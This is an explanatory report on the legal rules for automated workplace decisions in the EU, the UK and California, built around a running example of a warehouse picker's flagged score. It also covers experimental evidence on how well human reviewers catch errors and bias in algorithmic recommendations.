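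One EU ruling concerned companies that produce a score and leave the decision to somebody else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks estimates of how likely people are to repay. A person who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a low score.

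The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank, not the agency, would have to explain a score that only the agency could explain. The same gap can arise between an employer and a supplier that scores applicants or staff for it. After SCHUFA, such a supplier can't assume that the rules on automated decisions don't apply to it just because someone at the employer clicks "reject".

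The ruling is less clear about an employer that runs the software itself. Such an employer can't shift responsibility to a second organisation, so the question is the ordinary one of whether the manager's involvement was meaningful. "Draws strongly" is also vague when managers follow the software less often than "almost every time". A manager who follows 95% of the flags may be rubber-stamping them, or the flags may be good. To tell which, someone has to look at what the manager read and did in individual cases.

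### Why Uber's reviewers did not count

The other way to avoid Article 22 is to point to a team of reviewers. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, which meant the drivers lost their work. Uber argued that specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

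The appeal court considered the human part of Uber's process little more than symbolic, because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had and had closed drivers' accounts without hearing their side. The Ola ruling was mainly about transparency. The court ordered the company to explain how it used fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers.

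Uber lost because it couldn't prove that its reviewers did anything that might have changed the result. This standard is stricter than the one in the ICO's lateness example, where it is enough for a manager to look at the data. The difference may come from the stakes, since a warning is less serious than losing all of one's work through an app. An employer in the EU takes a risk if it reviews dismissals only by rereading the software's own data.

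In a later, simpler case against the same company, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022 (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these deactivations involved no human review. Uber has appealed.

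The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has chosen automated hiring decisions as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. National regulators will then ask employers much the same questions as the ICO did.

### The UK now permits more automation

Since 5 February 2026 the UK has had different rules from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that it isn't retroactive. An employer no longer needs consent, a contract or a specific law to let software make a significant decision. But it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention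 and contest the result.

The old, stricter restrictions still apply to decisions based even partly on special category data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or union membership. For example, if the warehouse's software used sickness records to adjust Marta's target, those restrictions would apply to an automatic warning based on that target.

The Act also put the test for human involvement into legislation. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO regards this as a clarification of its long-standing advice. Before the Act, calling a tool decision support was often the only practical way to use it lawfully. Now an employer can automate openly if it provides the safeguards. An employer that wrongly believes it has a human decision-maker probably provides neither a real review nor the safeguards,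 and the ICO found employers in this position.

The guidance on this is still a draft. The ICO consulted on it until 29 May 2026, and *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is final. By July, the ICO had scheduled the final version for "Winter 2026". On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

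Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice, which Arnold & Porter expects in 2027 (*The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026). Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance. Breaches of the underlying law can already lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

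### California's SB 947

California regulates the employment decision directly. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 but signed its successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and its rules apply from 1 July 2027. Legislators amended SB 947 many times before it passed, so much of the commentary describes duties that the final law doesn't contain.

The chaptered (final) text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The process must also issue a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human discretion, and must materially affect people. Lawyers at CDF Labor Law (2026) point out that the definition isn't limited to products sold as AI and that the law applies to public and private employers of any size. The definition excludes calculators and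 databases, but that exclusion probably wouldn't cover the software Marta's employer uses, even if it only divides one number by another, because it recommends a written warning.

Three uses are off limits whoever makes the final decision. An employer may not use a system to break labour, safety or civil rights law or to prevent compliance with it. It may not use one to infer a protected characteristic, such as an employee's religion or disability. It also may not use one to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers, for example by guessing who is likely to complain about unpaid overtime and moving them to worse shifts.

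The rules on human involvement apply only to discipline and termination, not to hiring, promotion, pay or rostering. Under these rules, an employer that let software cut Marta's hours from 36 to 12 would need a reviewer only if the cut was disciplinary.

The employer may not rely solely on the system when deciding to discipline or terminate an employee. If the employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews (which may include customers' online reviews).

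The word "or" causes a problem here, because Tom could open the scan log, redo the division and get 85 again. He would have used data that produced the output, and the output would have passed, but he would have checked only the software's arithmetic. An earlier version was tougher. In the summer of 2026, the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, which lists the bill as one the association opposed, described a duty to carry out an "independent investigation", but those words are not in the final law.

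The final law does bar the employer from using an output for the decision if the employer can't corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Marta's score is arithmetically correct, but it is incomplete because it leaves out four hours of training. The rule helps her only if the reviewer finds that out, and the law doesn't clearly require the reviewer to look beyond the log. Even if the score fails review, the employer can still warn her if it has enough other evidence.

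An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the employee a separate, plain-language written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name a human contact, and explain that the employer may not retaliate. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced a copy of the worker's last 12 months of data with this description, and dropped both the rules on deactivating workers' accounts and a right for workers to sue for damages.

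Enforcement therefore rests mainly with the state's Labor Commissioner, who may investigate and issue citations, and with public prosecutors. The penalty is $500 per violation, so forty unlawful warnings might cost $20,000. A plaintiff can also seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue for some labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, but SB 947 doesn't address whether they can do so here.

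The burden of proof may matter more than the penalty. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer with no record of the review will struggle to prove either.

A union and an employer can also waive the law in a collective agreement, provided the agreement does so in clear and unambiguous terms, sets pay and working conditions, and itself protects workers from algorithmic management. The last condition ensures that workers keep some protection, but there is no minimum standard for it.

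### Solely, primarily, substantially

"Primarily" should cover more cases than "solely", and in California it does, but SB 947 defines neither word. Suppose Tom has the flag, two complaints from colleagues and a mediocre appraisal from last year, and he issues the warning. Whether he relied primarily on the flag could depend on how much weight he gave it in the end, or on whether he would have opened Marta's file without it. The second reading covers nearly every case that starts with a flag. Because notice requires only one letter and the employer has the burden of proof, a careful employer would assume the second reading and send the notice.

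California's privacy regulations, adopted by the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2025, cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. They define this as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, which is closer to "solely" than the word "substantially" suggests. For a person's involvement to count, that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements are very close to the ICO's test. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. SB 947 leaves the regulations in place for the businesses they cover.

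The wording of rules on automated decisions is a poor guide to how strict they are. The EU's "solely" covers decisions that a person only rubber-stamps and, since the SCHUFA ruling, some scores that another organisation relies on heavily. California's "substantially" means roughly what "solely" means in Britain.

The privacy regulations list suspension, demotion and termination among the decisions they cover, but not written warnings. To compare all four sets of rules, suppose the flag recommends suspending Marta for a week without pay. The table gives the likely result under each, though a court could disagree with several entries.

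| What Tom does | EU, Article 22 | UK since February 2026 | California, SB 947 | California privacy regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the software suspends her | Solely automated, so the employer needs an exception | Solely automated, so the employer must provide safeguards | Unlawful | Covered |
| Approves the flag in fifteen seconds | Solely automated | Solely automated | Unlawful, since nobody corroborated the output | Covered |
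| Redoes the sum from the scan log, then approves | Doubtful | Doubtful | Arguably lawful, with notice | Doubtful |
| Hears Marta, checks other records, then decides | Human decision | Human decision | Lawful, with notice if the flag was still the main basis | Not covered |

The same recalculation of Marta's score could satisfy SB 947 but fail in Amsterdam. An employer that operates in both places would do best to design its reviews to meet the stricter standard.

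In the last row, the more thorough Tom's review is, the fewer formal rights Marta has under these rules. In Britain, the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply when there is meaningful human involvement, and in California, an employer that didn't rely primarily on the flag doesn't have to give her the notice or the description of her data. This makes sense if the review was real, but if it only looked real, she has lost both the review and the means to discover that it was missing. The ICO's insistence on a record partly addresses this, because someone else can at least check the record.

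### Reviewing Marta's flag

Under the strictest of these rules, a review of Marta's original flag, which recommended a written warning, might go as follows.

Tom looks at the data behind the score before he considers the recommendation. He checks how the software calculates the score, then opens the scan log. There are no scans for four hours on Wednesday, but outside that gap her pace is close to the median of 100 picks an hour. A week of slow work would give the same score as a normal week with a gap, so he knows the score doesn't describe what happened.

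The scanner log doesn't show why Marta's scans stopped. She might have been training someone, waiting for a conveyor to be repaired or sitting in the canteen, and all three would leave the same gap. Tom therefore needs evidence from outside the scanner data. He asks Marta about Wednesday before telling her what he is inclined to do, and she says she was showing a new colleague the aisles. He checks this with the colleague, the shift supervisor and the induction schedule. If she had given a different reason, he would have checked the maintenance log or the list of heavy orders.

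Tom can work out what would overturn the flag before the answers come in. At 3,060 picks, Marta reaches the threshold of 90 if she spent 34 hours or less picking, so he only has to confirm two hours of training, even if the supervisor isn't sure about the other two. With all four hours confirmed, her rate is about 96. Other pickers may have unrecorded training hours too, and correcting everyone's figures would push up the median. But at a rate of 96, Marta would fall below the threshold again only if the median rose above 106.

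If nobody could confirm the training, Tom still wouldn't have to issue the warning. The unexplained gap would be a reason to ask more questions, and he would have to consider whether one poor week justifies a warning at all. A warning would be easier to defend if her rate stayed below 90 after he removed every hour with a known explanation, if earlier weeks showed the same pattern, and if she had had a chance to respond. Even then, the decision would be his, and he couldn't justify it by saying that the system recommended it.

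**What he writes down.** The record can be short, but a stranger should be able to follow it:

- Flag: score 85, threshold 90, recommendation of a first written warning. Opened Monday, 9.10.
- Read: calculation method, scan log, Marta's scores for the previous eight weeks.
- Asked: Marta, the new colleague and the shift supervisor. All three confirmed training on Wednesday from 8.00 to 12.00, and the induction schedule matches.
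- Result: 3,060 picks in 32 hours, about 96 an hour. The score was incomplete.
- Decision: no warning. Flag removed from Marta's file, and Marta informed.
- Follow-up: asked the analyst to exclude training hours from the calculation and to check who else had been flagged for the same reason.

The last entry matters to people Tom doesn't manage. If he only clears Marta's flag, the next picker who trains a colleague will get one too, perhaps from a manager who doesn't ask why.

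All this might take Tom twenty minutes per flag, so forty flags a week would take more than thirteen hours, a third of his working time. He can't review a sample and approve the rest, because the unreviewed warnings would be automated decisions. The warehouse could give him those hours, fix the formula so that training no longer counts as picking time, or lower the threshold until the software flags only as many people as managers have time to review.

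## Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Marta avoids a warning because Tom spends twenty minutes on her file and asks what happened on Wednesday. The legal tests for human involvement assume that managers with enough authority, training and time will find the software's mistakes. Experiments give this assumption only limited support. People who review a software recommendation tend to shift their judgement towards it even when it is wrong or discriminatory, and they also reject much sound advice. Most of the experiments are about hiring, so they are only indirect evidence about warnings and dismissals.

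### Choosing applicants with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. Each time, they saw a job description and the CVs of five men. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants had four minutes to pick three men for interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

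Participants did this once without advice and three times with recommendations from a simulated AI system. One set of recommendations was neutral. Another was moderately biased, at rates that the researchers took from tests of real language models, and the last was severely biased, recommending men from one group only. Half the design reversed the usual stereotype, to see whether people would also follow a bias in the less familiar direction. They did. For the better-paid jobs, the researchers' statistical model gives these results:

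| Recommendations | How often the software favoured white applicants | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| White applicants only | 100% | 90% |
| Other group only | 0% | 9% |

When the software was moderately biased, the reviewers corrected essentially nothing. When it was severely biased, they resisted its recommendations about one time in ten, and slightly more often for low-paid jobs. The software influenced even participants who thought its advice was poor. When it recommended only non-white applicants for well-paid jobs, these participants were still 44.6% less likely to prefer white applicants than they were without advice.

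Each participant saw only one moderately biased screen and one severely biased screen, too few to show that the software was biased. The four qualified men were also equally good, so accepting the advice didn't make the shortlist worse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people are careless, but better evidence that someone who approves cases one at a time can't correct a bias that shows up only in the totals.

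### Professionals who discriminated and also ignored good advice

The participants in the Washington experiment were members of the public, and experienced personnel staff might do better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

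This experiment had a measurable right answer. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public, who served as the job applicants, had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each personnel professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants, with their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose whom to hire from each pair. They earned money for every sum their chosen applicants had got right. The bankers made similar choices about whom to trust with a loan.

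About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality. It favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, and the researchers told this group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality.

People followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, even though they had been told what it did. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair model. With the generic model, people discriminated against women, and Italians also lost out. The fair model did not reduce bias over nationality.

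Yet these professionals often didn't follow the software's advice. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, and those with software earned no more than those without. The researchers had trained the models on the same 528 applicants, so the advice was probably better than an employer could expect for new ones. The professionals let some discrimination through and also wasted much of the software's accuracy.

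One plausible reason people in the Washington experiment copied the software much more closely than those in the European experiment is that their applicants were interchangeable, so they had no reason of their own to disagree with it. The applicants in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview score, which professionals have opinions about. If so, managers will rely on software most when they know least about a case, which is also when they are least able to spot an error.

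The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the software and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

### Earlier experiments on noticing and correcting errors

A reviewer can correct a biased score without recognising the bias. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) showed 260 German speakers a simulated tool that scored applicants for two jobs. Half of them saw a version that scored Turkish applicants about 10% lower than equally qualified Germans. When asked directly, only 54 of the 130 people who had seen this version said that it favoured Germans. Fifteen of the 130 who had seen the unbiased version said the same, so some of the 54 may have been guessing.

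On average, people still edited the scores in the right direction, raising those of Turkish applicants and lowering those of Germans. But the corrections were uneven. For the manager's job, people who saw the biased version raised one Turkish applicant's score by 4.7 points and the other's by less than one. People who edited more were no more likely to report a bias. So if an employer relies on managers to report faults, they may correct scores one by one for months without telling anyone that the tool has a problem.

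Human reviewers' corrections sometimes do harm. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants chose whether to take estimates from a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate. Some had to accept the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

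Letting people adjust the model's estimates raised the share of choices in its favour from 66% to 73% and made people more confident in their predictions. But the predictions got slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 when people couldn't adjust the estimates. People changed 63% of the estimates, but they were less likely to adjust one that was badly off (60%) than one that was closer (64%), and when they did adjust a bad one, they changed it by less.

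A difference of 0.6 points is small, and predicting maths results isn't a personnel decision. The more important limitation is that participants had exactly the same facts as the model and couldn't ring the school to learn more. Participants in the hiring experiments couldn't question applicants or call former employers either. Tom found Marta's missing hours by asking people about something the scanner doesn't record. An experiment in which reviewers only reread the file shows what to expect from managers who check only what's on the screen, but not how often questions like Tom's reveal a mistake.

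### More overriding is not better review

Even if managers accept too many of the software's recommendations, overruling it more often may not improve their decisions. The best-known evidence comes from Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who studied job tests at 15 service-sector firms. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, reports that in this study, managers who seemed to make more exceptions to the test results had worse hires on average. This is a correlation, and managers who make many exceptions may differ in other ways. But it comes from real firms, and it is evidence against assuming that a manager who often disagrees with the software is using good judgement.

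Better software can also make reviewers worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an experiment on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues with higher-quality AI. This is probably because people stop making an effort when the advice is nearly always right. An employer that improves its software therefore can't assume that its reviewers will keep catching the remaining errors.

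Good reviewers may have to reject most of the software's flags. Suppose an employer has 1,000 staff, 50 of whom have a real performance problem. Its software catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It therefore raises 40 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, and misses 10 people with a problem. About seven in ten flags are wrong, but a manager who has heard that the tool "catches 80%" may well assume that most of them are right.

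At ten minutes a file, reviewing all 135 flags takes 22.5 hours. If the reviewers uphold 90% of flags regardless of merit, they remove nine or ten wrong flags and four correct ones, leaving about 86 wrong flags and 36 correct ones in place.

Review raises the share of flags that are right only if reviewers uphold right flags at a higher rate than wrong ones. If they uphold a share *r* of the 40 right flags and a share *w* of the 95 wrong ones, the share of upheld flags that are right is 40*r* / (40*r* + 95*w*). When *r* and *w* are equal, that share is 40/135, or 30%, the same as before review.

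| What reviewers do | Right flags upheld | Wrong flags upheld | Share of upheld flags that are right | Share of all flags overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold everything | 40 | 95 | 30% | 0% |
| Uphold 90%, regardless of merit | 36 | 85.5 | 30% | 10% |
| Uphold 50%, regardless of merit | 20 | 47.5 | 30% | 50% |
| Uphold 90% of right flags and 30% of wrong ones | 36 | 28.5 | 56% | 52% |

The reviewers in the last two rows overrule about half of all flags. An employer that tracks only how often managers disagree with the software would rate the two groups equally, although one is guessing and the other spares 66 or 67 people an undeserved warning. Even the better group leaves 28 or 29 people wrongly flagged, and it probably needs more than ten minutes a file. Reviewing all 135 files would take 45 hours if each took the twenty minutes Tom spent on Marta's. None of the reviewers in the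 table finds the 10 people the software missed, because those files never reach a reviewer.

### Warnings, training and test cases

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers that the software makes mistakes. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Check the box!* with 93 people, nearly all students. Participants picked five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that showed how well each applicant fitted the job. The researchers had planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it didn't recognise an Austrian academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

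One group read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. In the first task, this group opened about 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8 in a control group. Across all participants, those who checked more chose better applicants. Yet the warned group didn't choose significantly better applicants than the control group, though it rated its own decisions higher, at an average of 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. If an employer surveyed its managers after such a warning, their answers would suggest that it had worked, even if their choices hadn't improved.

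Another group read that data protection law forbids purely automated decisions, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. They reported feeling more responsible, but they didn't check more or choose better. This suggests that naming a decision owner may not be enough to produce careful decisions, though the result isn't conclusive, because the task was easy (every group averaged more than four correct picks out of five) and the sample was small. Kupfer and colleagues also point to earlier research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they decided, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. For Tom, this would mean asking which records he opened and whom he spoke to, as well as whether the warning turned out to be justified.

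Showing people a system's errors may work better than telling them about the errors. Kupfer and colleagues cite process control experiments in which participants who saw the system fail during training later relied on it less. In a flight simulation, people who learned what automation bias is and why they should check did better than people who were only told to check. Crews of two were as prone to the bias as pilots working alone. This suggests that an employer shouldn't expect much from a second manager's approval, particularly if that manager sees the first one's decision.

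Kupfer and colleagues also suggest planting errors in the live system and pointing them out to reviewers who miss them, though they didn't test this. In personnel work, the planted cases would have to be invented or long closed, so that no employee gets a warning because of a test. Such cases would also let the employer estimate *w*, which it can't do from ordinary files because nobody knows for certain which flags are wrong. If a manager upholds nine of ten planted wrong flags, the employer has good reason to doubt that manager's other approvals. It should also plant some correct flags, because otherwise a manager who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

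The evidence for bias training is weaker than its publicity suggests. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to detect unconscious associations. In the paper itself, task order had a significant effect overall, but no comparison between particular groups was significant, so Wilson and colleagues describe the 13% as a trend.

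### Timing, effort and the design of the screen

Many people recommend that reviewers form a view before they see the score. The reasoning is sound, because a manager who has already written "normal week, gap on Wednesday" has something to compare the score with, but the evidence for the practice is weaker. Kupfer and colleagues describe one experiment in which people who saw an automated ranking before reading about the applicants were less satisfied with their decisions, and less sure of their own ability, than people who saw it afterwards. This finding is about how people felt and doesn't establish that those who saw the ranking afterwards chose better.

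Judging first is also harder with flags than with job applications. Tom knows that the software has flagged Marta as soon as her file arrives, since only flagged files reach him. The warehouse could mix in unflagged files and hide which are which until he has written down his view. Adding one unflagged file for each flagged one would double the reviewing time, but managers might also find some people the software missed.

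Time pressure probably makes matters worse, but these experiments don't measure by how much. Wilson and colleagues, for example, gave everyone the same four minutes. The evidence on effort is better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions from AI when a correction took extra work. Many personnel systems also make corrections take extra work, because approving a flag takes one click and discarding it requires a form. An employer could ask for a written reason in both cases, or make neither choice the default.

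Reviewers may miss mistakes because of the checking task itself. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the marks an AI system had given to 82 test answers. That is about 15 seconds per answer, the same time Tom would have for each flag if he approved forty in ten minutes. Many participants tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

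Software can help with that choice. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a method that estimates the bias in each hiring decision and ranks the most suspect ones first for review. Checking the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, while checking 5% at random found 6%. But the method isn't designed to catch other errors, such as an employer counting a woman's training hours as picking time. In Britain, flags that nobody reviews also remain automated decisions under the law. A ranking like this is therefore safer for choosing which files get a forty-minute review than for choosing which files to leave unreviewed.

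Most studies of reviewers are short laboratory experiments, which can't show how the work feels after several weeks. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises, and the tutors read anonymised conversations and commented on at least five a week, on top of their teaching. The researchers sat in on the weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires. Because this was action research, which tries to improve a situation while studying it, they also made six changes to the tutors' screens in the last weeks.

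The tutors had found the task repetitive and lonely, and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The new screens included a filter that let them choose which conversations to read, which made the work more interesting, and a way to share cases, which gave them a sense of community they valued. They were still unsure whether their comments mattered, and had some reason to be, since the course used the comments to update the assistant only once. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for this, because the problem is how the oversight is organised.

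Eight tutors on one course are a weak basis for general advice, and the researchers didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught. Still, the complaint matches that of the Italian and German professionals, who never found out whether they had been right. Tom asked the analyst to take training hours out of the formula. If that doesn't happen and he clears the same kind of flag every week, he will have less and less reason to ask questions.

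### Does requiring human review make flawed software acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that better screens and training are enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of software used by public bodies. These policies rely on people to spot and correct bad recommendations, and the evidence indicates that people mostly can't. If that is true, Green argues, the policies make it acceptable to use software that would otherwise look too unreliable or too controversial, because everyone can point to the person who checks it. They also shift blame towards that person.

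The tool in the flag calculation is wrong seven times in ten, which would be indefensible if it issued warnings by itself. A manager's approval makes it sound much more reasonable, although 86 of the 95 wrong flags may still go through. If the employer instead improved the tool so that it wrongly flagged 5% of people, it would produce 47 or 48 wrong flags before any review. That is as many as would remain if reviewers discarded half of the original flags at random, but improving the tool would lose no right flags. Review would also take less than 15 hours, down from 22.5.

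Green proposes to replace reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. Before a public body adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the body could go ahead only after democratic approval. The institution would thus have to prove that reviewers can find the errors, instead of simply relying on them to do so. An employer held to the same standard might have to measure *r* and *w* in a trial before issuing any warnings.

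The proposal is harder to apply to a private warehouse, which has no electorate. A works council or a regulator could take the public's place, but many workplaces have no works council, and regulators can't examine every tool before its first use.

One can also accept Green's evidence and draw a milder conclusion. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues cite Sterz and others, who argue that oversight is effective only if the reviewer has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (they aren't exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. On this view, reviewers fail in experiments because such conditions are missing, and the remedy is to supply them. The two positions overlap, because an employer that had to prove it met all four conditions would be doing much of what Green asks. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction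 on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, takes a position between the two. It calls for a move from individual oversight to an integrated system, in which employers monitor outcomes continuously and give reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

A stronger objection to Green is that reviewers can learn things no audit of the software would show, as Tom did when he asked about Wednesday. This supports keeping a reviewer who talks to the staff concerned, but not one who only rereads the score.

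People may also want a human decision for its own sake, as Adams-Prassl's argument from dignity implies. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which job seekers chose between descriptions of hiring processes that differed in several features at once. They were about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a process in which AI made suggestions and a person decided than one in which AI decided alone. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% had almost exactly the same effect. The right to appeal made them about 16 points more likely to choose a process, and a bias audit only 7.

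Both sides can use these figures. If applicants care as much about a human decision as about avoiding two thirds of the errors, an employer that removes the human takes away something they value, even if accuracy improves. But the job seekers were responding to a description, and couldn't know whether the person in it would read their application or approve it in fifteen seconds. So an employer can gain their confidence with either kind of reviewer, which is what worries Green. The audit, the option closest to the institutional checks Green prefers, did the least to win them over.

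## Who answers for the result: the supplier, the employer or the manager?

When Tom upholds a wrong flag, he has failed to catch someone else's mistake. The law mostly holds his employer responsible for the result, and courts and legislators have begun to hold the supplier responsible too, but they seldom hold Tom responsible. Within the company, however, Tom often gets the blame because his is the only name on the warning.

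### What each party can see and change

Gray and Rice, whose scheme grades tools by risk, also group the people and companies behind a tool by what they control. The last column of this table is partly inferred from their account.

| Party | What it controls | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the underlying model | Training data, model design, safety tests before release, limits on what the model can do | Which employers use the model, and on whom |
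| Supplier | Adapting the model to personnel work, guardrails, testing, documentation, the settings on offer | The employer's staff records, and what managers do with the output |
| Employer | Which features are on, who has access, what review takes place, what staff learn about the tool | The training data and the reasons for the design |
| Manager | Whether to act on one output | The settings, and other managers' cases |

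At Marta's warehouse, the only parties involved are the supplier, the employer and the manager, because the software only does arithmetic. If the supplier added a language model to draft Tom's warning letters, the model's maker would be involved too.

Contracts and technical barriers often prevent suppliers from accessing their customers' data, so they test for bias on public, aggregated or synthetic records. The employer has the real records but didn't design the tool and may not know its weak points. Gray and Rice therefore want the supplier to disclose the tool's purpose, its training, its test results and the groups for which nobody has validated it. The employer should then test the tool on its own workforce, and the contract should require both to share what they find.

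In one example, a supplier discloses that it trained a CV screener on one industry and never validated it for people with unconventional schooling. A logistics company reads this and adds human review for the applications the tool flags. In another, a personnel team notices that a screener puts forward fewer candidates from one region after an update. The company's AI committee can pause the tool and ask the supplier for help. The employer and supplier have to solve this together, because the employer sees the change in candidates and the supplier knows what the update changed.

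An employer that combines products from several suppliers remains responsible for the whole process. Gray and Rice describe a financial firm that uses a CV parser, a skills matcher and an interview scheduler from three suppliers. The firm has to explain to applicants how the products work together, because no supplier's documentation covers this.

The guidance is less demanding of suppliers in places. For instance, if a regulator investigates an employer, the supplier should "consider" sharing information "where possible". An employer that needs the formula to defend itself would want a firmer promise. Workday, one of the suppliers whose staff contributed to the guidance, is currently arguing in court that its customers make the decisions.

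In Marta's case, the supplier should have warned that the scanner can't distinguish training from idleness. The employer could have discovered this before launch by running the software on data from a week when it knew who was training whom, whereas Tom can discover it only one picker at a time.

### What the EU AI Act asks of each

The AI Act turns part of this division into law. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit, to decide on terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. Gray and Rice read the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as suggesting that a tool that recommends vacancies to job seekers falls outside this class.

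Article 14 is addressed to the supplier, which the Act calls the provider. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
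- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

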